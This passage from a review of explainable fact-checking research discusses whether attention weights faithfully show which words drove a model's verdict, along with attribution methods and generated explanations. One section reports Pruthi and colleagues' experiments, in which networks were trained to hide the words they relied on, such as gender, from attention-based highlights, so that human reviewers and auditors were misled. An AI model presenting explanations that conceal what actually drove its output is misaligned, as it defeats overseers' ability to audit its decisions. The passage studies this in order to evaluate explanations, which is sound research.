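The loss measures the errors that training tries to reduce, and γ sets how much errors in the evidence labels count. Because the labels depend on attention, correcting them also changes the fact-checker's attention. Bussotti and Papotti compared this with a version in which the classifier learns separately and cannot affect the fact-checker. They also prompted two language models to pick out the relevant evidence before giving a verdict. The scores below are F1 for finding the pieces that human annotators marked as evidence.

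| System | FEVEROUS | SciFact | FM2 | AVeriTeC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, trained separately | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| RoBERTa, trained together | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| DeBERTa, trained separately | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.67 |
| DeBERTa, trained together | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Phi-4 mini, trained separately | 0.56 | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.26 |
| Phi-4 mini, trained together | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.77 |
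| LLaMA 3, prompted | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| GPT-4o mini, prompted | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.64 | 0.80 |

FEVEROUS extends FEVER to evidence in tables, SciFact contains claims about scientific findings, and FM2 comes from a game in which players write claims that are hard to check. Joint training raised the score in all twelve comparisons and sometimes improved the verdicts as well. RoBERTa's accuracy rose from 0.67 to 0.79 on SciFact but stayed at 0.86 on FM2.

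Bussotti and Papotti say that the method helps Phi-4 mini less than the other two models. Phi-4 mini is a decoder-only model, the type behind most current chatbots, which processes text from left to right. They suggest that such models shift attention away from the original words towards representations built up along the way. Phi-4 mini had the lowest final evidence score of the three on every dataset except SciFact, and its verdicts barely improved. But its evidence labels improved more than the other models' on SciFact and AVeriTeC, so the results only partly fit their explanation.

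The results show that attention can carry enough information to recover the evidence people chose, provided the system learns from examples of those choices. They don't show that people and models focus on the same material by default. The system also marks whole pieces of evidence, which is easier than finding the phrase "National Board of Review" within a sentence. Some of the irrelevant evidence was added artificially, and Bussotti and Papotti acknowledge that this makes it easier to recognise.

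### Comparisons with human attention

Several researchers have tested whether models' attention resembles human attention when it has not been trained to. In an early test in 2016, Abhishek Das and colleagues gave people a blurred image and a question about it, and asked them to sharpen the parts they needed to see to answer. They used rank correlation to compare the resulting maps with the attention maps of neural networks answering the same questions. Rank correlation is 1 when two maps put the regions in the same order of importance and around 0 when the orders are unrelated. People's maps correlated with one another at about 0.62, but the networks' maps correlated with people's at only about 0.26. A program that predicted where people look in an image without knowing the question did better, at 0.49, partly because both it and the people favoured the centre of the picture.

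Cansu Sen and colleagues ran a similar comparison for text in 2020. Crowd workers decided whether Yelp reviews of restaurants and businesses were positive or negative and marked the words that indicated the sentiment. The researchers compared these marks with the attention of networks trained on the same task. Networks that read the text in both directions came closer to the human marks than those that read it only forwards. The resemblance weakened as reviews got longer, which is discouraging for fact-checking, where a system may have to search dozens of passages for one relevant sentence.

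Marked words show what people consider important after some thought. Oliver Eberle and colleagues (2022) instead compared transformers' attention with the eye movements of 12 people who read sentences either to judge their sentiment or to find a relation, such as where someone worked. Further training on the task did not make the models' attention more like the gaze of people doing that task. Gaze is also a poor record of reasons, because readers look longer at long or unfamiliar words. Someone checking the film claim might look longer at "grave digger" because it is odd, not because it settles the verdict.

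A language model can also choose the words itself. In 2024, Stephanie Brandl and Oliver Eberle asked four language models to classify texts and name the words that justified their answers. The models classified sentiment in English, Danish and Italian, and looked for signs of forced labour. Brandl and Eberle compared the models' choices with the words people had marked and with those found by layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces a model's output back through the network to the input words. The models' choices agreed with people's better than the traced words did.

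This isn't surprising, because a model learns from a great deal of human writing in which people give reasons. It can name important words the same way it answers any other question, without reporting its attention weights or any other measurement of its processing. The prompted models in Bussotti and Papotti's comparison also did fairly well with no training on the datasets, and on AVeriTeC they nearly matched the systems trained on human evidence labels. Asking a model may therefore work better than reading its attention weights for finding the words people would choose, but a match with people's choices doesn't show that those words affected the model's answer.

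### Training attention on human highlights

Stacey and colleagues tried to make the weights themselves more human. They used the highlights and written explanations for e-SNLI's sentence pairs. They gave every word that a person had highlighted or mentioned an equal share of a target distribution and every other word zero. Then they penalised the model for the squared difference between its attention aᵢ and the target dᵢ:

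total loss = task loss + (λ / H) × Σₕ Σᵢ (aₕᵢ − dᵢ)²

H is the number of heads being trained, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If a person marked "Board" and "Review" in the invented example, each word would have a target of 0.5. The weights of 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03 would give a penalty of about 0.10, and training would move weight from "Board" to "Review".

Before this training, BERT's attention had almost no overlap with people's highlights in the first sentence, where its token F1 was 0.0003, but it scored 0.50 in the second. After the researchers trained three attention heads, the scores rose to 0.57 and 0.69. DeYoung and colleagues found that individual e-SNLI annotators scored about 0.80 against the majority, though they calculated the score differently.

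The model's answers changed much less. Accuracy on the standard test set rose from 89.77% to 90.17%. On HANS, a test built to catch models that rely on superficial patterns, it rose from 56.83% to 58.42%, and on ANLI, another difficult set, it did not improve. These small gains seem to come from what people highlighted, because a version trained on shuffled highlights did worse than the original model. But BERT was already right about nine times in ten on the standard test set when its displayed attention looked almost nothing like human highlights. A poor match is therefore weak evidence that a model will get the answer wrong.

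A good match is also harder to interpret after training. A highlight might resemble a person's marks because the model has come to use those words or because the penalty rewarded the resemblance. In Stacey and colleagues' model, the share of attention on the first sentence rose from 31.1% to 54.8% in the layer below the trained heads, although they had not trained that layer directly. So training changed more than the highlights, but researchers still need other tests to establish whether the highlighted words determined the answer.

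### What a perfect highlight leaves out

Even if a system had none of these problems and highlighted "the grave digger" in the film claim and "National Board of Review" in the evidence, exactly as a person would, the reader would still have to work out how the two phrases relate. If the claim had named the National Board of Review, the same words in the evidence would have been the right ones to highlight for a verdict of "supported".

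One of Stacey and colleagues' examples shows that a model can focus on the right words and still misjudge how two sentences are related. The first sentence mentions a grin, and the second says that someone is happy. A human annotator explained that "One must be happy in order to have a big grin". The trained model put its attention on "grin" and "happy", as the explanation would suggest, but wrongly answered that the first sentence neither implied nor contradicted the second. A reader who saw only the highlighted words could not tell that the model had missed the connection.

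A display can supply some of the missing comparison. Yang, Vega-Oliveros and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable Fact-Checking Through Question Answering*, built a fact-checker that generates questions from a claim, answers each one from both the claim and the evidence, and uses attention to weight the questions. One claim was that Lee MacPhail died at home at the age of 92, but the evidence gave his age as 95. The system put 84% of its attention on versions of the question about his age and displayed the answers "92" and "95" side by side. For the film claim, it might show "the grave digger" next to "National Board of Review" as answers to the question of who selected the film.

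Even then, the reader has to decide whether two different answers conflict. Another of the system's questions was where MacPhail died. The answer from the claim was "at his home" and the one from the evidence was "Delray Beach, Florida". Both are true, because his home was in Delray Beach. Yang and colleagues' system gave this question little weight, but the display doesn't show why one difference matters and the other doesn't.

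Negation causes a similar problem. If the evidence were that the National Board of Review did *not* select the film, a highlight could include "not", but it couldn't show which part of the sentence "not" applies to. Attention weights are also always positive, so they can't distinguish a word that counted towards a verdict from one that counted against it. Bussotti and colleagues illustrate a display that colours supporting sentences green, refuting ones red and irrelevant ones grey. This shows the direction of each sentence's effect, but not the reason for it.

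When the verdict is "not enough information" because a fact is missing, attention weights can't show what is missing, because they always sum to 1 and so still fall on some of the available words. For such claims, Bussotti and Papotti label evidence as useful if it is necessary but not sufficient for a verdict. That is reasonable, but the highlight looks the same as one for evidence that settles the claim. On FEVEROUS, their models scored 0 out of 1 at identifying claims with too little information, even after refined attention had made them much better at finding the right evidence.

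Highlights also can't show background knowledge or assumptions that the input doesn't state. dEFEND can sometimes get around this limit because its input includes comments. In the story about Iranian citizenship, the evidence a reader needed was a fact about presidential powers that someone had written in a comment. The explanation was good because the system highlighted a reason that a person had already written.

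Finally, a highlight doesn't show the order of the reasoning steps. A fact-checker could justify the film verdict by finding a sentence about the best film of 2007, identifying who made the selection, comparing that name with the one in the claim, and concluding that they differ. The highlight shows both names at once. This matters more when the evidence comes in several pieces. For the claim about Obama's birthplace, a highlight can mark the sentences about his birth in Hawaii and Hawaii's place in the US, but the reader has to combine them. That is easy with two short sentences, but with five passages, a table and a date to calculate, two readers could reconstruct different arguments from the same perfect highlight.

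## Whether the highlighted words drove the model's decision

A highlight built from attention suggests the marked words drove the model's decision. In 2019, several research groups tested whether this was true and disagreed about what their results meant.

These studies mostly examined a type of network called an LSTM, which was common before transformers replaced it. An LSTM processes a text one word at a time, updating a running summary. A bidirectional one (BiLSTM) does this forwards and backwards and produces a vector for each word. A single attention layer then computes a weighted sum of these vectors, which the network uses to produce its answer. Each text gets one set of weights, so researchers don't have to choose between heads and layers. But these networks are far smaller and simpler than today's language models, so the figures below describe the models of their time.

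### Attention compared with other measures of influence

If attention weights explain a prediction, they should roughly agree with other measures of which words mattered. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) compared attention weights with two such measures. A word's leave-one-out score is how much the model's output changes without that word. Its gradient is how fast the output changes when the word's input changes very slightly. The tasks included judging film reviews, sorting news articles, finding diabetes in hospital discharge notes, answering questions and natural language inference.

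For each text, Jain and Wallace ranked the words by each measure and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau:

τ = (pairs of words in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

If two rankings put 70 of 100 pairs in the same order and 30 in the opposite order, τ is 0.4. Across the datasets, the BiLSTM's attention had an average correlation of 0.08 to 0.47 with gradients and 0.05 to 0.44 with leave-one-out scores. In a simpler network, where each word's vector contained no information about the other words, the correlation with gradients was 0.48 to 0.84.

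Jain and Wallace suspect that the difference arises because the BiLSTM mixes information from different words. When its attention layer weights the vector for "Board", that vector may also contain information about "selected" and "film", so a reader can't tell from a large weight which of those words contributed.

Kendall's tau counts every pair of words, including pairs of unimportant words whose order is close to random, and this noise could lower the scores. Jain and Wallace acknowledge this but point out that the noise should also lower the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out scores. Those two measures still agreed with each other more than attention agreed with either, except on the natural language inference dataset, whose task is closest to fact-checking. There, attention's correlation with leave-one-out scores was 0.43 to 0.44. Jain and Wallace leave open whether the measures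 agree on the top few words, which are the only ones a highlight shows.

### Different weights, same prediction

In their other test, Jain and Wallace changed the weights. They reasoned that if very different weights would produce the same prediction, the original weights can't explain it. They first shuffled each text's weights 100 times at random. Then they searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while moving the prediction by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering).

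Jain and Wallace often found alternative attention weights that differed from the originals almost as much as possible but barely changed the output. For one negative film review, the BiLSTM put the most attention on "waste". An alternative set of weights moved that attention to "was" and left the output at 0.01, where 0 is negative and 1 is positive. Shuffling the weights typically changed the output by only 0.006. Notes about patients with diabetes were an exception, because a few words in them nearly determine the diagnosis, and moving attention away from those words did change the prediction.

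In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) objected that no network had produced these alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had overwritten the weights separately for each text, although a network learns to compute its weights together with everything else it learns. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that a second explanation doesn't make the first one false. A film review in one of the datasets has 179 words on average, and the network reduces them to a single number, so many different weightings will produce the same number.

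Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests of their own on the classification tasks. The simplest gave every word the same attention weight. On two news datasets this barely affected the F1 score, which went from 0.964 to 0.960 on one and from 0.942 to 0.934 on the other. On the diabetes notes it fell from 0.775 to 0.706. Changing the attention weights in a network that does equally well without learning them shows little about networks that need learned attention, so they dropped the news datasets.

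Next, they trained eight networks that differed only in their random starting values, to see how much attention weights vary when no one tries to make them differ. The weights varied little on short film-review sentences but a lot on notes about patients without diabetes. For those notes, the very different weights that Jain and Wallace found are therefore less surprising than they first seemed.

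The remaining two tests belong together. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained an adversary, a complete network that had to imitate the original's predictions while using different attention:

loss = difference in predictions − λ × difference in attention

Here λ sets how strongly training rewards attention that differs from the original model's. The adversaries matched the original F1 scores with average differences in attention of 0.41 to 0.51, out of a maximum of about 0.69. So a network can make nearly the same predictions with quite different highlights, although Wiegreffe and Pinter found this harder than overwriting the weights one text at a time.

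They then froze various sets of weights and gave them to a simple network that processed each word without its context. If the weights identified useful words, the simple network should do well. The table shows its F1 scores.

| Weights given to the simple network | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film-review sentences | Full film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for every word | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
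| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Taken from the original BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Taken from the adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The BiLSTM's weights helped on every dataset, and the adversary's weights did much worse on all but the anaemia notes. Ordinary attention therefore picks out words that are useful for the task, but this doesn't show that the BiLSTM's own predictions depended on those words. For example, "waste" is a good clue to a negative review whether or not a particular network used it.

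It is also unclear how far these findings apply to fact-checking. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that the same adversarial method failed to produce different attention weights on question answering and natural language inference tasks. Shikhar Vashishth and colleagues argued in 2019 that attention matters much less when a network classifies one text than when it relates two. A fact-checking model relates a claim to its evidence, so tests on film reviews may exaggerate how easily someone could replace its attention weights.

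### Removing what got the most attention

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, used an easier test for attention. They examined only whether the largest weights fell on the vectors that most affected the steps after the attention layer, and ignored everything before it. Their networks sorted Yahoo Answers questions into ten topics and predicted the ratings of Amazon, Yelp and IMDb reviews. Serrano and Smith set chosen weights to zero and rescaled the rest to sum to 1, because the networks had not been trained with a smaller total.

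In networks that weight whole sentences, removing the sentence with the most attention usually changed the output more than removing a random one. But for 84% to 90% of texts, depending on the dataset, neither removal changed the final answer. This may be partly because texts repeat information. For example, several sentences in a question about sport might each identify the topic, so deleting one leaves the others.

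Serrano and Smith therefore removed items one at a time, starting with the one given the most attention, until the answer changed. They repeated this in order of gradients, calculated this time for the attention weights. If the gradient order needs fewer removals, attention ranked some less important items near the top. In ten of the 16 networks that mixed information between words or sentences, the gradient order needed fewer removals for more than half the texts. In all 16, it needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as the attention order did.

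Many networks kept their original answer until most of the items had been removed. The answer changed much sooner in networks that mixed each word only with its close neighbours, and sooner still in those that did no mixing. In the networks without mixing, attention identified important items about as well as gradients, or better. A different test on different networks thus produced the same pattern, which supports Jain and Wallace's explanation. Transformers mix information between words at every layer, so the problem is probably not limited to LSTMs.

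### Training a model to hide the words it uses

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, trained networks to keep attention off chosen words while still using them. They added a penalty to the normal loss:

penalty = −λ × log(1 − total attention on the forbidden words)

With λ at 1, the penalty is 0.69 if the forbidden words get half the attention and 0.01 if they get 1%.

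The clearest case involves film reviews. Pruthi and colleagues attached a random sentence from Wikipedia to each review and trained BERT with a penalty for attention to any word in the review. Before the penalty was added, the review got 59.0% of the attention that they measured, and BERT was right 90.8% of the time. Afterwards, the review got less than 0.001% of the attention, but BERT was still right 90.6% of the time. Its accuracy without the review was 50.4%, no better than guessing, so it must have been using words that a highlight would show as irrelevant.

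Pruthi and colleagues found two ways a model can use a word while giving it little attention weight. A BiLSTM can move information about the word into the vectors of neighbouring words before the attention layer weights them. In a test where pronouns determined the right answer, a BiLSTM was still right more than 99% of the time after the researchers set the pronouns' weights to zero. A network that can't move information between words can instead make the word's vector larger. A weight of 0.01 on a value of 100 contributes as much as a weight of 0.5 on a value of 2, but a highlight shows only the weights.

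The method also worked on tasks where attention clearly helps. When a network had to reverse a sequence of words, the attention on the correct word fell from 94.1% to 0.01%, but accuracy only fell from 100% to 99.8%. With equal attention on every word, accuracy was 88.1%. But the method didn't work on the film reviews, where a BiLSTM's accuracy fell from 76.9% to 61.0%.

To test whether such highlights mislead people, the researchers used networks that decided from a short biography whether someone was a surgeon or another kind of physician, with data adjusted to make gender a strong clue. Three graduate students looked at 50 highlighted biographies from each of two BiLSTMs, one with ordinary attention and one with manipulated attention. Both networks relied on gender and were about 96% accurate. The students said that gender had influenced 66% of the predictions with ordinary attention,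 but none with manipulated attention. They rated the manipulated highlights 2.67 out of 4 for trustworthiness, compared with 3.00 for the ordinary ones. Three students is a very small sample, but their answers were almost identical.

Ordinary training includes no such penalty, so the experiment doesn't show that attention usually misleads in this way. But because it can, attention is poor evidence in an audit. If a company's fact-checking model puts no attention on the speaker's political party, a regulator can't conclude that the party had no effect on the model's verdicts.

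### What counts as an explanation

Some of the dispute is about what "explanation" means. Wiegreffe and Pinter distinguish several senses. In one, a part of a model is transparent if people can understand what it does. Attention weights meet this standard to some extent, because people can understand that a network gave "Board" a weight of 0.64 when it added up its vectors.

"Attention is not not Explanation" also considers another sense of explanation, taken from the computer scientists Cynthia Rudin and Mark Riedl, in which an explanation only has to be plausible. Several different explanations can be acceptable in this sense, so Jain and Wallace's alternative weights are no objection. The right test is to ask people whether an explanation is plausible, which Jain and Wallace did not do.

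Jain and Wallace asked whether the words with high attention weights were responsible for the prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter are closer to them on this question than the two papers' titles suggest. They agree that alternative weights matter here, and that their own adversarial models should worry anyone who wants attention to provide the one faithful account of a decision.

### Scoring a highlight by deleting words

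The tests so far mostly concern attention in general. DeYoung and colleagues included two scores in ERASER that apply to an individual highlight from any method. Let p(x) be the probability that the model gives its verdict after reading the whole text x, and let r be the highlighted words:

comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without r)

sufficiency = p(x) − p(r alone)

A good highlight has high comprehensiveness, because the model needed the marked words. It also has low sufficiency, despite the name, because the marked words alone should produce nearly the same probability as the full text.

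Suppose a model gives "refuted" a probability of 0.90 for the film claim. Without "National Board of Review" in the evidence, the probability falls to 0.40. If those are the only words of evidence left, it is 0.85. (The claim stays in place throughout.)

comprehensiveness = 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50

sufficiency = 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05

Both scores support the highlight. If "supported" is the only other verdict available, the deletion even reverses the answer.

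Either score can mislead on its own. The model that refutes the claim because grave diggers don't give out film awards would give "refuted" a probability of 0.90 whatever the evidence. Its sufficiency would be a perfect 0, but its comprehensiveness would also be 0, which shows that the marked words had no effect. But if the evidence named the Board twice and the highlight marked only one mention, deleting that mention might leave comprehensiveness at 0 even though the model had used the name.

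For methods that score every word, DeYoung and colleagues deleted or kept the highest-scoring 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words and averaged the results. They tested attention, gradients and random scores on a model that combined BERT with an LSTM. They also tested LIME, which deletes many random combinations of words from a text, records the model's outputs, and fits a simple formula that scores each word.

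| Method | FEVER comprehensiveness | FEVER sufficiency | e-SNLI comprehensiveness | e-SNLI sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.037 | 0.122 | 0.105 | 0.583 |
| Gradient | 0.059 | 0.136 | 0.180 | 0.472 |
| LIME | 0.212 | 0.014 | 0.437 | 0.389 |
| Random | 0.034 | 0.122 | 0.081 | 0.487 |

The most direct evidence here about fact-checking comes from FEVER, where attention was almost no different from random scores, at least in this model. LIME did far better, but the comparison favours it because LIME chooses its words by deleting words, and the evaluation scores are also based on deleting words.

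A common objection to these scores is that deletion creates unnatural text. Without its marked words, the film evidence reads "and the selected the film as the best of 2007". A model trained on normal sentences may become less certain because the sentence is broken, not because it has lost the reason for its verdict. The random scores partly address this objection, since random deletions also break sentences but lower the probability much less than LIME's do. However, deleting the subject of a sentence may do more damage than deleting a few scattered words. In 2019, Sara Hooker and colleagues dealt with the same problem in image classifiers by removing pixels and retraining the model on the altered images, so that it was familiar with such images. But the test then measures the retrained model instead of the one whose verdict needs explaining.

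Another option is to build a system that can use only the words it highlights. In ERASER, one BERT model selected sentences and a second gave a verdict from those sentences alone. This system scored 0.877 on FEVER, slightly higher than the model in the table, which read the full text and scored 0.870. DeYoung and colleagues regard such highlights as faithful by construction. The design guarantees that the second model received only the selected sentences, but it doesn't explain why the first model chose them or how the second used them.

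### Whether other methods give better highlights

Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, found it odd that researchers kept judging attention by its agreement with gradients. If gradients are good enough to serve as the standard, a developer who wants to know which words mattered could use them directly. Attention weights describe one point in the computation, where each vector may already contain information from several words. Methods designed to score input words usually follow the whole path from the input to the output. They also take little effort to run; a gradient, for example, needs about one line of code and one extra backward pass through the network.

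A gradient alone measures how sensitive the output is to a word, which is different from how much the word contributed. If the output rises by 5 for each unit of some input, but that input is 0 in this text, the model is sensitive to it and yet it has contributed nothing. Multiplying the gradient by the input corrects for this:

score of word i = gradient for word i · vector of word i

Another problem is that when a model is almost certain, small changes to any word barely affect the output, so every gradient is close to 0. A method called Integrated Gradients starts from an empty or neutral input and moves towards the real text in small steps. It averages the gradients along the way, then multiplies the average by the difference between the real and the neutral input. Averaging over these steps captures the words' influence before the model became certain.

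Bastings and Filippova limit their argument to developers who want faithful scores for words. They accept that attention could be useful to other people and for other purposes, and that some alternative methods are unreliable. They also say that scores for individual words cannot fully explain a complex network's prediction.

Choosing an alternative is difficult because the methods disagree. In *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022) compared attention with five attribution methods on a BiLSTM and on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. The five methods were LIME, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and two approximations of SHAP. DeepLIFT compares the network's internal activity on the real text with its activity on a neutral input, while SHAP divides the credit for an output among the inputs. For DistilBERT's attention, the researchers used attention rollout, which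 combines the weights of all the layers.

The methods agreed less on DistilBERT than on the BiLSTM. These are the average Kendall's tau correlations for DistilBERT on SNLI, the sentence pairs that e-SNLI explains:

| | LIME | Integrated Gradients | DeepLIFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| LIME | | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Integrated Gradients | | | 0.10 |

Attention agreed with DeepLIFT more closely than LIME or Integrated Gradients did. If low agreement proved that attention was unfaithful, it would prove the same about LIME and Integrated Gradients. Across all five datasets, the correlation between LIME and DeepLIFT ranged from 0.003 to 0.15. The correlation between Integrated Gradients and the version of SHAP based on it was higher, at 0.39 to 0.55, as expected for two methods that share most of their calculation. Some of the disagreement may come from how the methods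 order unimportant words, as in Jain and Wallace's comparison.

Neely and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop judging attention by its correlation with other methods. This conclusion undermines Jain and Wallace's first test, but not the experiments that changed weights or deleted words. Neely and colleagues recommend trying several methods and having people check which explanations fit human intuition for the task. But that check measures plausibility, so it can't show which method is faithful to the model.

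## How written fact-checking explanations are produced, and what they leave out

On the film claim, a highlight on "the grave digger" and "National Board of Review" would fit either of these written explanations:

> The evidence refutes the claim that a grave digger made the selection. It attributes the selection to the National Board of Review, an organisation that gives annual film awards.

> *Not enough information.* The evidence shows that the National Board of Review selected the film, but it does not rule out that a grave digger selected it too.

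Both explanations compare the two selectors. The first also gives a background fact about the Board, and the second identifies what is missing from the evidence. But a system free to add such statements could also falsely write that the Board's president was once a grave digger, and that sentence would look no different from the true ones. How likely such errors are depends partly on how the system produces its text.

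### Selecting sentences from a fact-checker's article

A system can avoid inventing sentences by copying them from an existing article. Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Fact Checking Explanations*, built a system that explains a verdict with four sentences from a professional fact-checker's article. They used articles from PolitiFact, which end with a short summary of the reasons for the rating. The articles averaged 904 words and the summaries 89. The system received the claim and the article without its summary, and had to choose sentences that could replace the summary.

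To train the system, the researchers needed to know which sentences it should select from each article, but the journalists had written their summaries in new words. So for each of 10,146 training articles, the researchers picked the four sentences with the highest ROUGE-2 score against the summary, which measures how many pairs of adjacent words two texts share. DistilBERT then learned to recognise such sentences.

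A separate network predicted the verdict, which was one of PolitiFact's six ratings from "true" to "pants on fire". The researchers also trained a joint version that produced the verdict and the explanation at the same time:

total loss = 0.9 × explanation loss + 0.1 × verdict loss

In the joint version, the verdict and the explanation use shared layers of the network, and neither feeds into the other. Joint training raised the F1 score for verdicts from 0.313 to 0.323 but lowered the explanations' ROUGE-2 score from 13.5 to 12.9 out of 100. The sentences used as training targets would have scored 22.2.

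People nevertheless tended to prefer the joint version's explanations to the separate version's. Three annotators ranked the explanations for 40 claims from first to third. For coverage of the important points, the journalists' summaries had an average rank of 1.48, the joint version 1.68 and the separate version 1.89. The annotators often disagreed (an alpha of 0.26), so the difference between the two systems is only suggestive.

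A worse explanation can score higher on ROUGE, which measures word overlap. For example, the US politician Marco Rubio claimed that over half of 1.3 million temporary mortgage modifications had defaulted. The separate version selected sentences that mostly repeated his claim, while the joint version included the deciding figure, that 699,924 of the modifications had been cancelled. The separate version scored higher because the journalist's summary also repeated the claim.

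Selected sentences can also lose their context. For a claim that a member of Congress had the worst attendance in her state, the separate version included a sentence beginning "That, again, compares to the median", but nothing that explained what "that" referred to. It ended with the article's question about whether she was the most absent member, but left out the answer.

Atanasova and colleagues also asked pairs of annotators to judge claims as true or false from the explanations alone. Both annotators were right for 40% of the journalists' summaries, 30% of the joint version's explanations and 24% of the separate version's. They disagreed on 47% of the journalists' summaries, perhaps partly because the dataset's creators had removed sentences that gave away the rating. But the disagreement also suggests that a system could closely match a professional's summary and still leave readers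 unsure of the verdict.

### Writing a new summary of the article

In *Explainable Automated Fact-Checking for Public Health Claims*, Kotonya and Toni (2020) let the system write its own sentences because they reasoned that many readers need the technical terms in health articles put in simpler words. Their dataset, PUBHEALTH, has 11,832 claims from fact-checking and news sites, each with an article and a journalist's explanation.

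Kotonya and Toni trained two separate models. A classifier received the claim and the five most similar sentences from the article, and labelled the claim true, false, mixed or unproven. The best version labelled 69.7% of claims correctly. The other model, already trained to summarise news stories, was trained further on the journalists' explanations and then summarised the whole article. Neither model received the other's output, so nothing ensured that the explanation matched the verdict. They left that problem to future work.

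The new sentences also introduced new problems. One fact-check addressed the false claim that under Obamacare, Medicare (public health insurance for older Americans) covers hospital patients aged 76 and over only if their primary care doctor admits them. The journalist explained that the law contains no such requirement. The model trained on health articles wrote instead that the law does not require Medicare to admit patients "after paying the Part B deductible". It continued, "It's not the same age limit on medicare coverage." The first sentence is grammatical but answers a different question, and the second has no clear meaning.

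### Working without the human fact-check

Both systems started from an article in which a professional had already explained the verdict. Guo and colleagues object that this is unrealistic, because no such article exists when a system has to check a new claim. If a fact-checker had written about the film claim, the article would already include a sentence contrasting the Board with the grave digger, and the system would only have to find or rephrase it. These experiments therefore measure how well software condenses a person's reasoning, but provide little information about whether it could have produced that reasoning from the evidence.

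Later systems relied less on human fact-checks. According to *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* (2026), Fengzhu Zeng and Wei Gao's JustiLM writes its justifications from retrieved documents and uses the human fact-check only as an extra signal during training. *Tell Me Why* (2024) again used PUBHEALTH, and had large language models explain each claim from a summary of the relevant context. It trained the models further in some tests and only prompted them in others.

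Xing, Baldwin and Lau (2024), in *Evaluating Evidence Attribution in Generated Fact Checking Explanations*, also used prompting. They gave a language model the claim, the verdict and a set of numbered evidence passages, and asked for an explanation that cited the passages. The model has to justify the verdict it is given, because the researchers expect such a model to be attached to a separate classifier. It may therefore also justify the classifier's mistakes. If the classifier returned "supported" for the film claim, the model would have to argue that the evidence supports it.

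Guo and colleagues' objection also seems to apply to some of Xing and colleagues' evidence. One claim was that Facebook would donate a dollar each time someone shared a photograph of a sick boy. One passage of the evidence on this claim already calls the post an example of a "long-running scam", which is a fact-checker's conclusion rather than raw evidence.

*Explainable Automatic Fact-Checking for Journalists Augmentation in the Wild* (Altoe, Pinto and Pinto, 2025) came closer to real conditions by starting with only the claim. A language model writes ten yes/no questions, five assuming the claim is true and five assuming it is false. For the film claim, these might include "Did a grave digger select the film as the best of 2007?" and "Did someone else make the selection?" The system searches the web for each question, leaving out fact-checking sites and anything published after the claim.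 It then summarises what it finds and answers each question "yes", "no" or "unverified".

A small classifier trained on 539 claims then chooses one of six ratings. Its only input is six numbers, the counts of each answer in the two groups of questions. Finally, a language model writes an article from the rating, the questions and the summarised evidence. The article could explain that the Board made the selection, even though the classifier never received the Board's name. After a study with 103 journalists, Altoe and colleagues concluded that such systems should assist journalists rather than replace them, partly because journalists need clear criteria for choosing sources and assessing their bias.

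### Testing whether an explanation is coherent

Kotonya and Toni considered ROUGE an incomplete measure of quality and defined three tests of coherence:

- *Strong global coherence* requires every sentence of the explanation to entail the claim, meaning that the claim follows from it.
- *Weak global coherence* requires that no sentence contradict the claim.
- *Local coherence* requires that no two sentences contradict each other.

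The two global tests suit true claims better than false ones. A good explanation of why the film claim is refuted has to contradict it. Kotonya and Toni dealt with this by treating a false claim and an explanation that contradicts it as neutral towards each other. The explanation then passes the weak test but fails the strong one, because a neutral sentence doesn't entail the claim.

Five annotators applied the tests to explanations of 25 claims. The table shows the percentage that passed.

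| Explanations | Strong global | Weak global | Local |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by journalists | 76.8 | 98.4 | 65.6 |
| From the model trained on other topics | 53.6 | 88.8 | 58.1 |
| From the model trained on health | 60.4 | 76.8 | 59.3 |

Training on health claims raised the ROUGE-2 score from 12.4 to 13.5, but fewer of the resulting explanations passed the weak global test. So an explanation can share more words with a journalist's and still be more likely to conflict with the claim. The size of the drop is uncertain because there were only 25 claims and agreement between annotators was modest.

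Oddly, a third of the journalists' own explanations failed the local test. This may be because explanations of mixed verdicts often list what is true about a claim and then what is false, which can look like a contradiction.

Kotonya and Toni also ran the tests automatically, using models trained on natural language inference. The models' results were fairly close to people's on weak global and local coherence. On strong global coherence, the models passed fewer than 9% of the explanations in every group, so they could not replace human judgment.

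None of the three tests checks an explanation against its sources. "The Board selected the film as the best of 2007. It announced the choice in Paris" is locally coherent even if there was no announcement in Paris. Guo and colleagues warn that systems that write their own sentences can invent facts like this and produce very misleading justifications.

### Invented facts, unsupported steps and omitted evidence

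Citations make it easier to catch an invented fact, but only if the cited passage supports the sentence. Xing and colleagues tested this by removing citations and asking people to put them back. Suppose an explanation of the film verdict cites passage 1 after the sentence about the Board's selection. The researchers would delete the citation, show annotators passage 1, and ask which sentences should cite it. The citation was probably accurate if they chose the sentence that originally had it, and probably in the wrong place if they chose another sentence or none. Xing and colleagues then calculated an F1 score for the overlap between the sentences the annotators chose and those that originally had the citation.

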